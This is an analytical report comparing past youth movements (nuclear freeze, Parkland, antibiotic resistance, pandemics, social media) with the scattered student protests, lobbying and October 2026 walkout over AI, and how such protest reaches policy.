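Many young people were afraid of nuclear war in the early 1980s. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) reviewed surveys from several countries. The share of American boys in their last year of high school who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7% in 1976 to 31% in 1982. In Finland, 81% of 12-to-18-year-olds listed war among their three main fears. In Sweden, 42% of 13-to-15-year-olds called nuclear war their greatest worry.

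Some of these results depended on how researchers asked. When 913 Californian pupils rated a list of 20 worries, nuclear war came third, behind a parent's death and bad grades. But only about a fifth of 356 pupils around Chicago mentioned nuclear issues when other researchers asked them an open question about the world's problems. Polls on AI show a similar difference between worries people choose from a list and worries they raise themselves.

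Few young people who feared nuclear war became active. In Beardslee's early survey of 1,143 American pupils, very few had taken an active position on the issue. Pupils learned about the danger mainly from television and school, and about half of the Californian pupils had never discussed it with their parents. Most pupils in a Toronto survey thought that they had no influence over whether a nuclear attack happened and that their parents had little.

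Toronto pupils who felt afraid of nuclear war almost every day were more likely than the rest to think they could influence politics. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* found that concern about nuclear war was associated with interest in government and a belief in one's own political influence, but only very weakly related to despair. The nuclear freeze campaign could therefore have found recruits in high schools.

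Adults led the nuclear freeze campaign, probably in part because of its methods. It worked through referendums, town meetings, churches and unions, where people under 18 had no vote or little standing. It also had no grievance specific to the young, since a nuclear war would kill people of all ages at once. According to *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), support for the freeze hardly varied by age. Children did form some antinuclear groups of their own. Ten-year-old Samantha Smith became famous for writing to the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov and visiting his country in 1983, but she did so as a goodwill ambassador rather than a protest leader.

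Most adults did nothing about nuclear war either. Fiske found that age did not reliably predict who became an activist. Activists held only somewhat stronger views than other Americans, but they thought about nuclear war much more often and believed that citizens could help prevent it. They also had friends and relatives who supported their activism.

Frightening images did little to turn worry into action. In November 1983, American television showed *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of nuclear war. Fiske reviewed many studies of its effects and found that people thought about nuclear war more for a few weeks, and some called antinuclear groups for information. But the film had no measurable effect on which policies people supported, and it brought no flood of letters to Congress or the White House. Campaigners who hope that realistic fiction will mobilize people against catastrophic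 AI risk should probably expect a similarly brief effect, unless they have something ready for viewers to join.

Fear of nuclear war faded as the Cold War ended. The share of American high school seniors who often or sometimes worried about it fell from 69% in 1984 to 22% in 1996, according to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems*. Each year's figure describes a new class, so it is unclear how much the 1984 seniors' own worry eased as they grew older. But the issue that most alarms one generation can evidently matter little to people born 12 years later.

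### School shootings and March for Our Lives

On 14 February 2018, a former pupil shot dead 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Within days, surviving pupils founded March for Our Lives, a campaign for stricter gun laws. By most estimates, more than a million people marched across the United States on 24 March.

The campaign had nearly everything that theorists of protest recommend. The shooting was sudden and its victims were identifiable. The survivors were old enough to speak for themselves, and opponents found it hard to tell them they did not understand the problem. The survivors blamed the National Rifle Association (NRA), which lobbies for gun owners, and the politicians who took its money. They wanted a ban on assault weapons and background checks on all gun buyers. They also complained that adults had let them grow up practising how to hide from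 a gunman. Congressional elections were eight months away.

Other school shootings had some of these features but led to no comparable youth movement. Two teenagers killed 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, and mothers led the largest protest that followed, the Million Mom March of 2000. In 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The surviving pupils were too young to organize a campaign, and mothers again took the lead. Less than two months after the 2018 march, a pupil killed ten people at a high school in Santa Fe, Texas, where many families opposed stricter gun laws.

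A shock with teenage survivors is therefore not enough to bring young people out. Local politics may explain the difference between Parkland and Santa Fe. Two things had changed between Columbine and Parkland. Teenagers could now reach the whole country through social media, and gun control groups founded after Sandy Hook were ready to help. One of them, Everytown for Gun Safety, gave grants to local marches. The youth branch of the Women's March called a school walkout for 14 March, and celebrities donated millions of dollars.

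Adults also made up most of the crowd, at least in Washington, where March for Our Lives held its largest event. The sociologist Dana Fisher surveyed marchers there and found that only about 10% were under 18, and that the adults were almost 49 on average. Young people led March for Our Lives, but the school walkouts fit the definition of a youth movement better.

The campaign's results were mixed. On 9 March 2018, Florida raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and let courts take guns from people they judged dangerous. The national march came two weeks later, so it cannot have caused the change, but Parkland pupils had already lobbied lawmakers in the state capital. Congress did not ban assault weapons, but it passed a more modest gun law in 2022 after another school massacre, in Uvalde, Texas.

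### Antibiotic resistance

Launer's *Can medical students do anything useful to support the antimicrobial resistance agenda?* (2022) reports that infections that resist antibiotics directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019. That year, according to the British consultancy Itad, England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, called for a campaign like that of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. No such campaign followed, and Zaman's *The drivers of global attention in complex and creeping crises* (2022) found almost no major protests on the subject anywhere.

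The number of deaths does not explain the silence about antimicrobial resistance (AMR). In *Where is the AMR rebellion?*, published in The Jordan Times, the economist Jim O'Neill, who led a British government review of AMR, compared it with the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. Ebola killed fewer than 12,000 people in the worst-affected countries, while AMR was killing about 25,000 a year in Europe alone. Yet Ebola was in the news for days, and governments acted quickly.

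Several published explanations concern how hard the harm is to see. For *Beyond symbolic participation*, Samwel, Biasiotto and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 campaigners aged 22 to 34 from 15 African countries. One said that people can picture a child with malaria or a person with HIV but have no such picture for resistance. O'Neill wanted death certificates to name resistance as a cause, which would at least make the deaths easier to count. Launer adds that medical students see resistance as a serious global problem but less often as a problem in their own hospital, whereas successful student campaigns have usually been about local issues.

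Zaman instead stresses the role of existing organizations, arguing that climate campaigners benefited from antinuclear and conservation groups that were looking for a new cause from the 1970s onwards. Greenpeace, for example, began as a campaign against nuclear tests. Campaigners on antibiotic resistance had no such network to build on. Of about 70 organizations that Zaman found working on the issue, more than 70% had a different main concern, such as farming or consumer rights.

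Patients have not mobilized against antibiotic resistance either. In *Barriers to accessing newer antibiotics*, one patient advocate described a seminar that reached 100 patients when 3,000 were affected. According to *Scaling up public mental health care in Sub-Saharan Africa*, existing ties, such as those between gay men, helped AIDS campaigners organize early. People with resistant infections usually have no reason to know each other.

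Zaman also argues that antibiotic resistance suffers from too little controversy. Experts have agreed about it from the start, and campaigners avoid confrontation, so ordinary people have no side to take. This argument may partly confuse cause and effect, because people tend to argue about issues that already have their attention. But resistance does lack the kind of adversary that Gamson says makes people indignant. Doctors, patients, farmers and drug companies all contribute to it, and nearly everyone has benefited from antibiotics.

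Some young people do work on antimicrobial resistance. Most of those whom Samwel and colleagues interviewed led or worked for civil society groups. *Youth as agents of change in raising AMR awareness in the community* (Venant, Stanley and colleagues, 2022) describes a Tanzanian group that trains schoolchildren to teach their families and neighbours about resistance. These groups mostly educate people and lobby officials, work that a search for marches alone would miss. In *There Will Be Fighting in the Streets*, McAdam, Sampson and colleagues warn that research on the 1960s has led scholars to equate movements with disruptive protest. But the groups are small and short of money. One campaigner said that unemployment makes it hard for young people to commit, because they have to take on several activities at once.

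Chemical pollution is a similar case. Blumenthal and Shalin (2026), in *Empowering Youth to Participate in Chemicals Management*, ask why it has no equivalent of Fridays for Future. They point out that it has no single target like the 1.5°C limit, few obvious ways for individuals to help, and no single moral story that connects its many harms. However, they took these three elements from research on the climate strikes, so their explanation has the selection problem. The freeze campaign grew very large even though people could not reduce the nuclear threat by changing their own habits, which suggests that a movement can do without obvious ways for individuals to help.

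### Pandemic preparedness

COVID-19 killed millions and closed schools across most of the world, but young people did not build a mass movement to prevent the next pandemic. The people who organized as victims were mainly bereaved adults, in groups such as Marked by COVID in the United States and COVID-19 Bereaved Families for Justice in the United Kingdom. Much of the street protest in those years opposed lockdowns and vaccine mandates.

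Some younger people did take up the cause. The campaign 1Day Sooner, founded in 2020, signed up thousands of volunteers, many of them young, who were willing to catch COVID-19 in vaccine trials. The United Nations' Youth for Biosecurity programme trains young scientists. Like the groups working on antibiotic resistance, both rely more on expertise than on large numbers of supporters.

Explanations for the lack of a movement for pandemic prevention come mostly from research on other disasters. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on relief after natural disasters but not for spending on preparedness, although each dollar spent on preparedness saved about 15 dollars in later damage. If voters behave similarly with pandemics, politicians gain little from preventing one. Campaigners also have no victims to point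 to when prevention works, because nobody can identify the people it saved.

This does not explain why young people in particular stayed away. Their risk of dying from COVID-19 was low, and they mostly lost schooling, work and time with friends. They could blame those losses on the virus or on the governments that imposed restrictions, and only blaming the virus leads naturally to a demand for preparedness.

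### Social media

Of these cases, social media is the most like AI. Its harms have identifiable victims, including teenagers who killed themselves after seeing material about self-harm, its companies have famous chief executives, and young people use its products every day. Emma Lembke founded the Log Off Movement as a teenager in 2020 and testified to the US Senate in 2023, and young campaigners run a coalition called Design It For Us. But neither group has brought large crowds onto the streets, and bereaved parents have been at least as prominent as young people in the campaign for new laws.

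One study suggests why unhappy users stay on TikTok. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American students wanted an average of $59 to give up the app for four weeks if other students kept using it, but would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to stop. Many students, then, use an app they wish did not exist, and they share an interest in a rule that applies to everyone. But the study did not cover protest, and a student who dislikes TikTok may still need it to reach people who would protest with her.

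Young people may also oppose the remedies for social media's harms. In December 2025, Australia barred children under 16 from having accounts on the main platforms. Adults had led the campaign for the law, and two 15-year-olds challenged it in the country's High Court. In Nepal, the government blocked 26 platforms in September 2025, and protesters who called themselves Generation Z brought down the government within days, though they were also angry about corruption. Even so, far more young people have taken to the streets over government bans on social media than over the harm caused by the companies that run it.

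### Comparing the cases

The table grades each case on the conditions that theories of protest emphasize. The grades are rough, and several are open to argument.

| Risk | Visible victims | Identifiable culprit | Simple demand | Generational claim | Existing organizations | Political opening | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mass youth movement, then decline |
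| Nuclear war | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Mass movement led by adults |
| School shootings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mass movement led by pupils |
| Antibiotic resistance | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Small youth groups |
| Pandemics | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Small groups, many led by adults |
| Social media harm | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Small youth groups, prominent parents |
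| AI | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Undecided in late 2026 |

All three mass movements had strong organizations to draw on and a demand that people could at least roughly repeat. The three risks without a mass movement lacked a simple demand, and fewer organizations made them their main concern. One of these risks, social media, has visible victims and an obvious culprit, so those two conditions are not enough to produce a mass movement.

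Visible victims do not seem to be necessary either, since the nuclear freeze campaign grew very large decades after the only nuclear attacks. It also grew without accusing adults of failing the young. But adults led that campaign, while both pupil-led movements did make the accusation. Accusing adults may therefore affect who leads a movement more than how large it gets. That would matter for AI, because campaigners have found it hard to blame older people for the technology.

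These patterns could easily be coincidences. Suppose a condition has nothing to do with protest and is present in three of the six past cases. There are 20 ways to choose three cases from six, so the condition has a 1 in 20 chance of matching the three mass movements exactly. With six such conditions, all independent, the chance that at least one matches is about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶).

Hindsight makes the problem worse. "Freeze" looks like a simple demand partly because the campaign made it famous. Endorsements from hundreds of groups helped the campaign grow, but they were also a result of its growth, because a popular cause attracts organizations that would have ignored an obscure one.

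The cases are also not independent. Thunberg has said that the Parkland pupils helped inspire her school strike, antinuclear groups turned into climate groups, and AI campaigners now borrow the word "freeze". If one movement copies another's methods, the features they share may reflect only imitation and not what brings young people out.

Researchers could get better evidence on AI by following McAdam and Boudet's example. They could list every university that signs a contract with an AI company, or every town where a company proposes a data centre, and record where protests occur and who leads them. That would give them dozens or hundreds of cases, chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out.

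## What young people have done about AI so far

By December 2026, young Americans had been lobbying on AI for six years and had taken part in a national day of protest. Reporters described crowds that day ranging from about two dozen people to "dozens", far fewer than at the climate strikes of 2019.

### Encode and other advocacy groups

Encode Justice, the best-known youth group working on AI, began as a campaign against Proposition 25, a 2020 California ballot measure. The measure would have replaced cash bail with decisions that relied on software estimating how likely a defendant was to miss court or commit another crime. The group's founder, Sneha Revanur, a 15-year-old from San Jose, thought such software was unfair to Black defendants. Voters rejected the measure by about 56% to 44%. The bail industry also spent millions of dollars opposing it, so the teenagers probably did not decide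 the result.

By 2023 the group now called Encode claimed about 1,000 members in 30 countries, fewer than the number of people who marched in Stockholm alone during the March 2019 climate strike. It gained influence by promoting bills instead. Encode was one of three official sponsors of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill that Encode also sponsored, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

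Encode also opposed OpenAI's plan to loosen its nonprofit's control over its business. In December 2024 it filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's request for a court to block the change. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. According to Calvin, the company wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. He accused OpenAI of using its legal fight with Musk to intimidate supporters of SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's support for Musk in court raised questions about who was funding it, but Calvin said that Musk was not funding Encode.

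By then Encode worked much like other lobbying groups, with a professional lawyer and paid policy staff. Working on a bill takes only a few people who can draft amendments and get meetings with legislators. But a small team depends on allies, which for SB 53 included other advocacy groups and the AI company Anthropic. A small team also can't show legislators that large numbers of young people care, the way a march can.

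Other youth groups rely on expertise too. In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, founded by students in North Carolina, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission together with Encode and a legal group. They accused the company behind the companion chatbot Replika of deceptive marketing and of encouraging users to become emotionally dependent.

### Protests at schools and universities

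In 2026 some students began to object to AI in public. On 8 May the real estate executive Gloria Caulfield told graduates at the University of Central Florida that the rise of AI was like the Industrial Revolution. Most of the audience booed her, according to ThePrint's *Northeastern, Columbia and more* (2026), and some people shouted that AI "sucks". Booing takes no planning, and the crowd was already there for the graduation, so the incident is poor evidence that graduates would turn up to a protest. But booing together, unlike answering a poll in private, let those who objected to AI find out that many others did too.

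Students at Columbia University in New York protested later that month, around graduation. One complaint was that the university had used an AI voice to read out graduates' names since 2025. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor, asked whether people would want an AI voice to officiate at their wedding. The university used the voice again in 2026 despite the objections. Brooklyn Tyner, an undergraduate, had broader complaints about pollution, misinformation and lost jobs.

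ThePrint also reports protests at Northeastern University in Boston over lecturers who used AI to plan lessons. In the best-documented case there, one student, Ella Stapleton, found traces of ChatGPT in her professor's course notes in 2025 and asked for a refund of about $8,000, which the university refused. She considered the professor's use of AI unfair because he had restricted students' own use of it.

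University contracts with AI companies give protesters a more definite target. Students at the University of South Carolina have opposed its $1.5 million deal with OpenAI since it was signed in 2025. The largest dispute concerns California State University, whose 23 campuses had about 460,000 students when it first gave them access to ChatGPT in 2025. Hyson (2026) reported in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* that students at San Diego State University demanded on 20 October 2026 that the system cancel its current three-year, $39 million contract with OpenAI.

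That is about $28 per student a year. The sum is modest, but the university announced its first OpenAI deal weeks after one of its campuses, Sonoma State, said it would close more than 20 degree programmes and all its sports teams. Opponents can therefore ask why the university found money for a chatbot. They also know who signed the contract and when it ends. But if they succeeded, students who rely on ChatGPT would lose free access, and there may be many of them. An April 2026 Gallup and Lumina Foundation study found that 57% of American college students used AI for coursework at least weekly.

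Younger pupils have protested over sexual deepfakes. In November 2024, pupils at Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania walked out over the school's response to AI-made nude images of dozens of girls. The head of the school and the president of its board left within weeks. Parents had also threatened to sue, so the walkout was only part of the pressure. Still, these pupils had identifiable victims, a school they could hold responsible and classmates who joined them, and they got a quicker result than the campaigns against university contracts.

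### The October walkout

Irreplaceable launched in August 2026 and called a national walkout for 20 October, two weeks before the congressional elections. Its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national labour unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). One organizer, Jeremy Ornstein, led a rally outside OpenAI in San Francisco. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* mentions a speaker with the same surname, probably the same man, at a Manhattan event held earlier that year by Humans First, which is also trying to build a grassroots movement.

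A news article about a student protest planned for October appeared on 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon publicly attacked Anthropic and OpenAI, so the warnings of early September did not prompt the plan. The warnings did give the organizers material for their website, and perhaps more supporters.

Irreplaceable's page first listed 18 partner organizations and later listed 22. At least five organize students or young adults: the Sunrise Movement, Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow, Blue Future and the Campus Climate Network. Most of these began with climate change or elections and already had members they could contact. The partners also included the Women's March, whose youth branch called the national school walkout after the Parkland shooting, and adult organizations such as National Nurses United and the consumer group Public Citizen. Anyone could register a new walkout through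 the website, so a campus without an established group could take part.

Participants demanded a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules for it, but their reasons for coming varied. At the State University of New York at Purchase, Ryan Dolinsky, a senior studying mathematics and computer science, told News 12 Westchester about the danger to coding and other entry-level jobs. Zoe Marks, another senior, worried that people could no longer write a basic essay without AI. At Fordham University in New York City, first-year student Quincy Aust called AI dangerous and unregulated. All three could support a freeze, but a narrower measure, such as a law to protect junior jobs or limits on AI in coursework, would not address all their concerns.

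KQED reported rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses, including in Los Angeles, New York and Florida. About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's office, and dozens of students walked out at Purchase. In Boston, organizers expected students from seven universities, including Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to join professors and workers outside the State House, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). They made this forecast two days beforehand, so it doesn't show how many people came.

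No national count of participants seems to exist. If about 50 sites each drew 25 to 100 people, the total would be 1,250 to 5,000. Even 5,000 would equal about one in 3,800 of the roughly 19 million college students in the United States, and some of the protesters were not students. A few large rallies could raise the total considerably, but the 50 sites would have needed 38,500 people to match the average climate strike event of September 2019, which drew about 770.

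Turnout looks better as a share of a single campus. Purchase has roughly 3,000 students, so a crowd of 30 to 90 would be 1% to 3% of them, not far below the 4% of Dutch respondents who joined the 1980s demonstration against cruise missiles. The AI walkout's main weakness may have been that it reached so few of the several thousand colleges in the United States.

The AI walkout was small and fell far short of Irreplaceable's plan to bring "millions of people into the fight" in 2026. A campaign can still grow after a small first protest, as the climate strikes did, but those strikes started with one pupil, while the walkout already had staff and 22 partner organizations.

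Campaigners are still pursuing the idea of a freeze. *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026), published on 1 December, discusses a report from the news site Semafor about a new campaign by opponents of AI who take the nuclear freeze as their model. The description fits Irreplaceable, which had used the 1982 rally in New York to promote its walkout. Rothman, who writes for the conservative magazine *National Review*, considers the comparison unflattering and recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer dismissed the nuclear freeze as strategically empty. The new campaign is evidence that organizers are still active, but not that students are still involved.

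### The Cornell walkouts

Less than two weeks before the AI walkout, students across the country protested over a sexual assault scandal at Cornell University. *Nationwide Walkouts Hit 40 States Over Cornell University Scandal* (Charles, 2026) reports walkouts in 40 states. This figure comes from Townhall, a conservative news site, and should be treated as approximate.

The Cornell protests may have been much larger than the AI walkout, but the figures for the two aren't comparable. The Cornell figure is 40 states, each of which could have had one small gathering or many large ones, and the AI figure is 50 cities and campuses. Comparing their sizes would require the number of sites and the turnout at each.

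The Cornell protests suggest that students were willing to walk out for a national cause that month, so exams, apathy or fear of missing class cannot fully explain why the known AI crowds were small. One possible explanation is that a sexual assault case has victims, accused people and a university whose response students can judge, while the harm to a graduate who never gets an interview because of AI is hard to see. Students also face the risk of assault on campus and can ask their university to do more about it.

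But the two causes differ in many other ways. Groups that support survivors of sexual assault have existed on American campuses for decades, and many students had probably protested about the subject before. It may also have received more news coverage. The order of the protests could matter too, since someone who had just missed a class for one protest might be less willing to miss another, or more confident about doing so. With only two protests to compare, researchers cannot separate these explanations.

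### Did professionals or donors create the protests?

Critics say that paid activists and wealthy donors created the campaign. Many blame effective altruism, a philosophy and network of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Its donors fund much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Wise (2026), in *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, reported that Irreplaceable was offering $2,000 a week for work on an "ostensibly grassroots" media campaign, and that one of its strategists worked for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with funding from effective altruists.

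The charge extends well beyond Irreplaceable. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges that a network of donors, political committees, research groups and advocacy organizations ran a premeditated campaign to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Trump administration has also attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom".

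Irreplaceable calls itself a "people-powered movement" and asks the public for donations. It says in its plan that people are already angry about AI and that its job is to turn that anger into political power. Critics of the administration's attack likewise told Forlini that the attack distracted from growing public concern.

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are spreading the claim that AI warnings are a paid influence campaign. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to publicize AI risk and that they deserve scepticism. He has a stake in the argument because he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticizes AI companies and that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025.

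The critics are right that professionals organized the October walkout. Pay of $2,000 a week is equivalent to $104,000 a year, a salary for experienced staff. But paying people to run a campaign is different from paying people to attend a protest. A shared strategist is evidence of a link between Irreplaceable and the Center for AI Safety, but doesn't show who paid for the group's launch or chose its demands. The group has also been open about its concern about catastrophe. Its recruitment form lists preventing superintelligence that threatens human existence as one of its aims.

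Young people's discontent with AI predates Irreplaceable, so the group cannot have created it. Gallup had found young Americans growing angrier about AI by March 2026, and the booing in Florida happened in May, three months before the group launched. Donors could have influenced opinion earlier. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the AI safety movement over a decade, and that some groups now pay online creators. The videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid a YouTube creator to make received 1.6 million.

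Money can buy attention for warnings of extinction. But the students at Purchase talked about jobs and learning, worries that young people could form by applying for work or watching classmates use chatbots. The small crowds also suggest that attention does not easily bring people out. Donors and professionals probably had more influence on the walkout's demands than on the students' worries, since far fewer Americans support a freeze than regulation.

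The school climate strikers and the Parkland pupils also had outside help, but they acted first and organizations joined them later. For the AI walkout, an organization chose the date and the demand, then looked for students. A better test of independence is whether students organize around their own aims. Students at San Diego State did this when they used the day of the walkout to oppose their university's contract.

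### Whether this is a youth movement

The protests are not yet a youth movement, because they have been brief and scattered and it is unclear how much young people lead them. Most people at the campus walkouts were probably students, but the rally outside OpenAI was open to everyone, and Boston's organizers invited professors and workers. Encode has had young leaders for six years but has not organized large street protests.

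It is harder to judge how young the walkout's leaders were, because most of the ages of Irreplaceable's organizers are unpublished. Several came from established unions and civil rights groups. Humans in Control, one of Irreplaceable's partners, appointed Jon Warnow as executive director in August. He has been organizing since at least 2008, when he helped found the climate group 350.org.

Irreplaceable plans to unite workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders with labour, consumer, child safety and climate organizations in 2027. The list does not include students, so the group does not seem to be aiming for a youth movement. That may be sensible, since older Americans are about as worried about AI as young ones. The plan resembles the nuclear freeze movement, in which young people took part but adults led.

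Local campaigns against contracts, or a second national walkout that students planned themselves, could change this judgement. The campus protests have had different demands and little visible coordination, and it is unclear how many of the students who took part in May were still active in October.

### Protest outside the United States

Young people's clearest success in protesting against an automated decision came in Britain in 2020, though the system was much simpler than today's AI. The government had cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, so England's exam regulator used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers predicted. The model used each school's past results and lowered nearly 40% of the predicted grades. Pupils who had lost university places protested outside the education ministry and chanted against "the algorithm". Four days after publishing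 the results, the government restored the teachers' grades.

Those pupils had all learned of their loss on the same morning, could compare their results with the predictions, and wanted something a minister could grant at once. Parents, politicians in the governing party and threats of legal action added to the pressure. AI in hiring rarely creates these conditions, because applicants receive rejections on different days and seldom know what a person would have decided.

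British activism on catastrophic AI risk involves fewer people but can require much more commitment. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at the University of Leicester who believes that AI could cause human extinction within two years. She paused her studies, volunteers for Pause AI, and helped organize an emergency protest after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. She told the magazine that she cried about the danger a few times a week. Her distress has evidently not kept her from acting, but the case of one committed activist doesn't show how common that is.

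In May 2023, more than 150 workers who had moderated content or labelled data for companies including Facebook and OpenAI voted in Nairobi, Kenya, to form a union. Many people in these jobs are young, but the workers organized as employees with complaints about pay and traumatic material. They wanted better treatment from the AI industry and did not ask it to stop developing AI.

### Young people who build or defend AI

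Some young people campaign against a slowdown. Wang's attack on effective altruists appeared in *The Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, nine days after the walkout. Its readers attend a university that has produced many of Silicon Valley's founders, and a freeze could deprive some of these students of a career. They are no more typical of young Americans than the protesters are, but campaigners who claim to speak for a generation need to consider their views too.

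Others are building AI companies. Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha were 22 when investors valued their company, Mercor, at $10 billion in 2025. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other skilled people to help train AI models, so its founders have profited from work that may reduce demand for graduates their own age.

Worry about AI can also lead young people into the industry. Student groups at Harvard and MIT run courses on catastrophic AI risk and help members find research or policy jobs, some of them at AI companies. A student who thinks AI might kill everyone can reasonably decide that she will achieve more through research than by protesting. If many of the most committed students make that choice, campus protests will lose some of their best potential leaders.

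## How youth opinion and protest reach AI policy

Young people can affect AI law by voting, protesting, lobbying, suing, or pressuring their schools and employers. In the United States, the November 2026 elections made new AI laws much more likely, but there is little evidence that young people's worry about AI decided the results.

### Where each route can fail

Broad agreement among voters is often not enough to change a law. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for more gun sales, yet a bill to require them failed in the Senate. Many supporters of the checks cared more about other issues, while some opponents voted on guns alone. AI regulation also has broad support, but so few people rank AI as their top issue that a politician risks little by ignoring that support.

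Young adults also lose influence by voting less than older people. Before the 2026 midterm elections, CIRCLE, a research group at Tufts University, found that 56% of young people said they were extremely likely to vote. Only about 27% of Americans aged 18 to 29 voted, according to Fortune's *Gen Z voters broke for Democrats 66% to 31% in the midterms* (2026). Pupils under 18, who encounter AI in the classroom every day, cannot vote.

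Lobbying needs far fewer people, as Encode's work on California's SB 53 showed. But a governor or president can veto a bill, and Congress can override state laws with a federal one. This override, called preemption, could undo a state law that a youth group had worked for years to pass.

Schools and universities can respond much faster than legislatures, but a decision to cancel a contract applies only to the institution that makes it. Employers respond mainly to people whose work they need. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI, but graduates who have not found jobs cannot put pressure on employers by striking.

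Young people have had mixed results in court on climate change. In 2023, 16 young plaintiffs won a case against Montana, whose constitution guarantees a "clean and healthful environment". Another 21 sued the federal government in 2015, but appeals judges ruled that courts could not order the remedy they wanted, and the Supreme Court declined to revive the case in 2025. American federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, which makes it hard to sue over an AI catastrophe that has not happened. Families who blame a chatbot for a teenager's death can show an injury, but many such cases settle privately. In January 2026, Megan Garcia and Character.AI agreed to settle her lawsuit over her son's death, so no jury decided whether the company was liable.

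### What protest does to votes and opinion

The effect of protest is hard to measure because people protest most where many already agree with them. Residents of a town with a large climate march may vote Green for the same reasons that they marched. Researchers therefore look for something that affected turnout at a protest but was unrelated to local politics.

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to estimate how the size of protests affects later votes and policy. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States that drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people. The paper compared counties where it rained that day with counties that were equally likely to have rain but stayed dry. The dry counties had bigger rallies, and later had stronger local Tea Party groups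 and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterms. The paper estimated that each additional protester led to 7 to 14 more Republican votes. Members of Congress from districts with large rallies also voted more conservatively.

This method assumes that rain affected later votes only by keeping people away from the rallies. Weather and politics both vary by region, so rain could by chance coincide with political differences and bias the results. The researchers adjusted for how often it usually rained and for earlier election results, which reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

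The closest evidence on a youth movement comes from Germany. In *The Power of Youth* (2022), Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues combined mobile-phone data on journeys with a list of nearly 4,000 climate protests to estimate how many people from each area had joined the Fridays for Future strikes. Areas with more strikers later gave more votes to the Green Party in state and national elections, and this result held under several methods of accounting for existing differences between areas. Most of the strikers were too young to vote, but the researchers found signs that parents had picked up their children's views, local newspapers had covered the environment more, and Green politicians had posted more about the climate.

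Brehm and Gruhl (2024) studied how climate protests affect public opinion, using a German survey whose interviewers happened to reach some people just before a protest and others just after it. Among 24,535 respondents, concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest, on average. Concern did not fall significantly after confrontational actions such as road blockades. An effect of that size would be too small to detect in a typical poll, and the study compared only the days around each protest, so the increase may have faded later.

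Protest can also backfire. Omar Wasow (2020) estimated that violent protests in the United States in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, whereas peaceful civil rights protests had helped the Democrats.

These results may not apply to AI. The Tea Party and the climate strikers each had a party that already shared their aims and could gain votes from their protests. American voters who wanted to slow AI had no such obvious choice in 2026. German parents may also have had more to learn from their children about the climate than American parents do about AI, since older Americans are about as worried as the young.

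The biggest difference between the October walkout and the Tea Party protests is scale. If the walkout drew 5,000 people, and each had the same effect as a Tea Party protester, it would have moved 35,000 to 70,000 votes across about 50 places. Even that estimate is generous, because the Tea Party had 18 months between its first rallies and the election to build local groups, while the walkout took place two weeks before polling day.

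### Was 2026 an AI election?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats by the law firm WilmerHale's count. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) calls AI "a newly prominent issue", because candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published by the news site Transformer, concludes more cautiously that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

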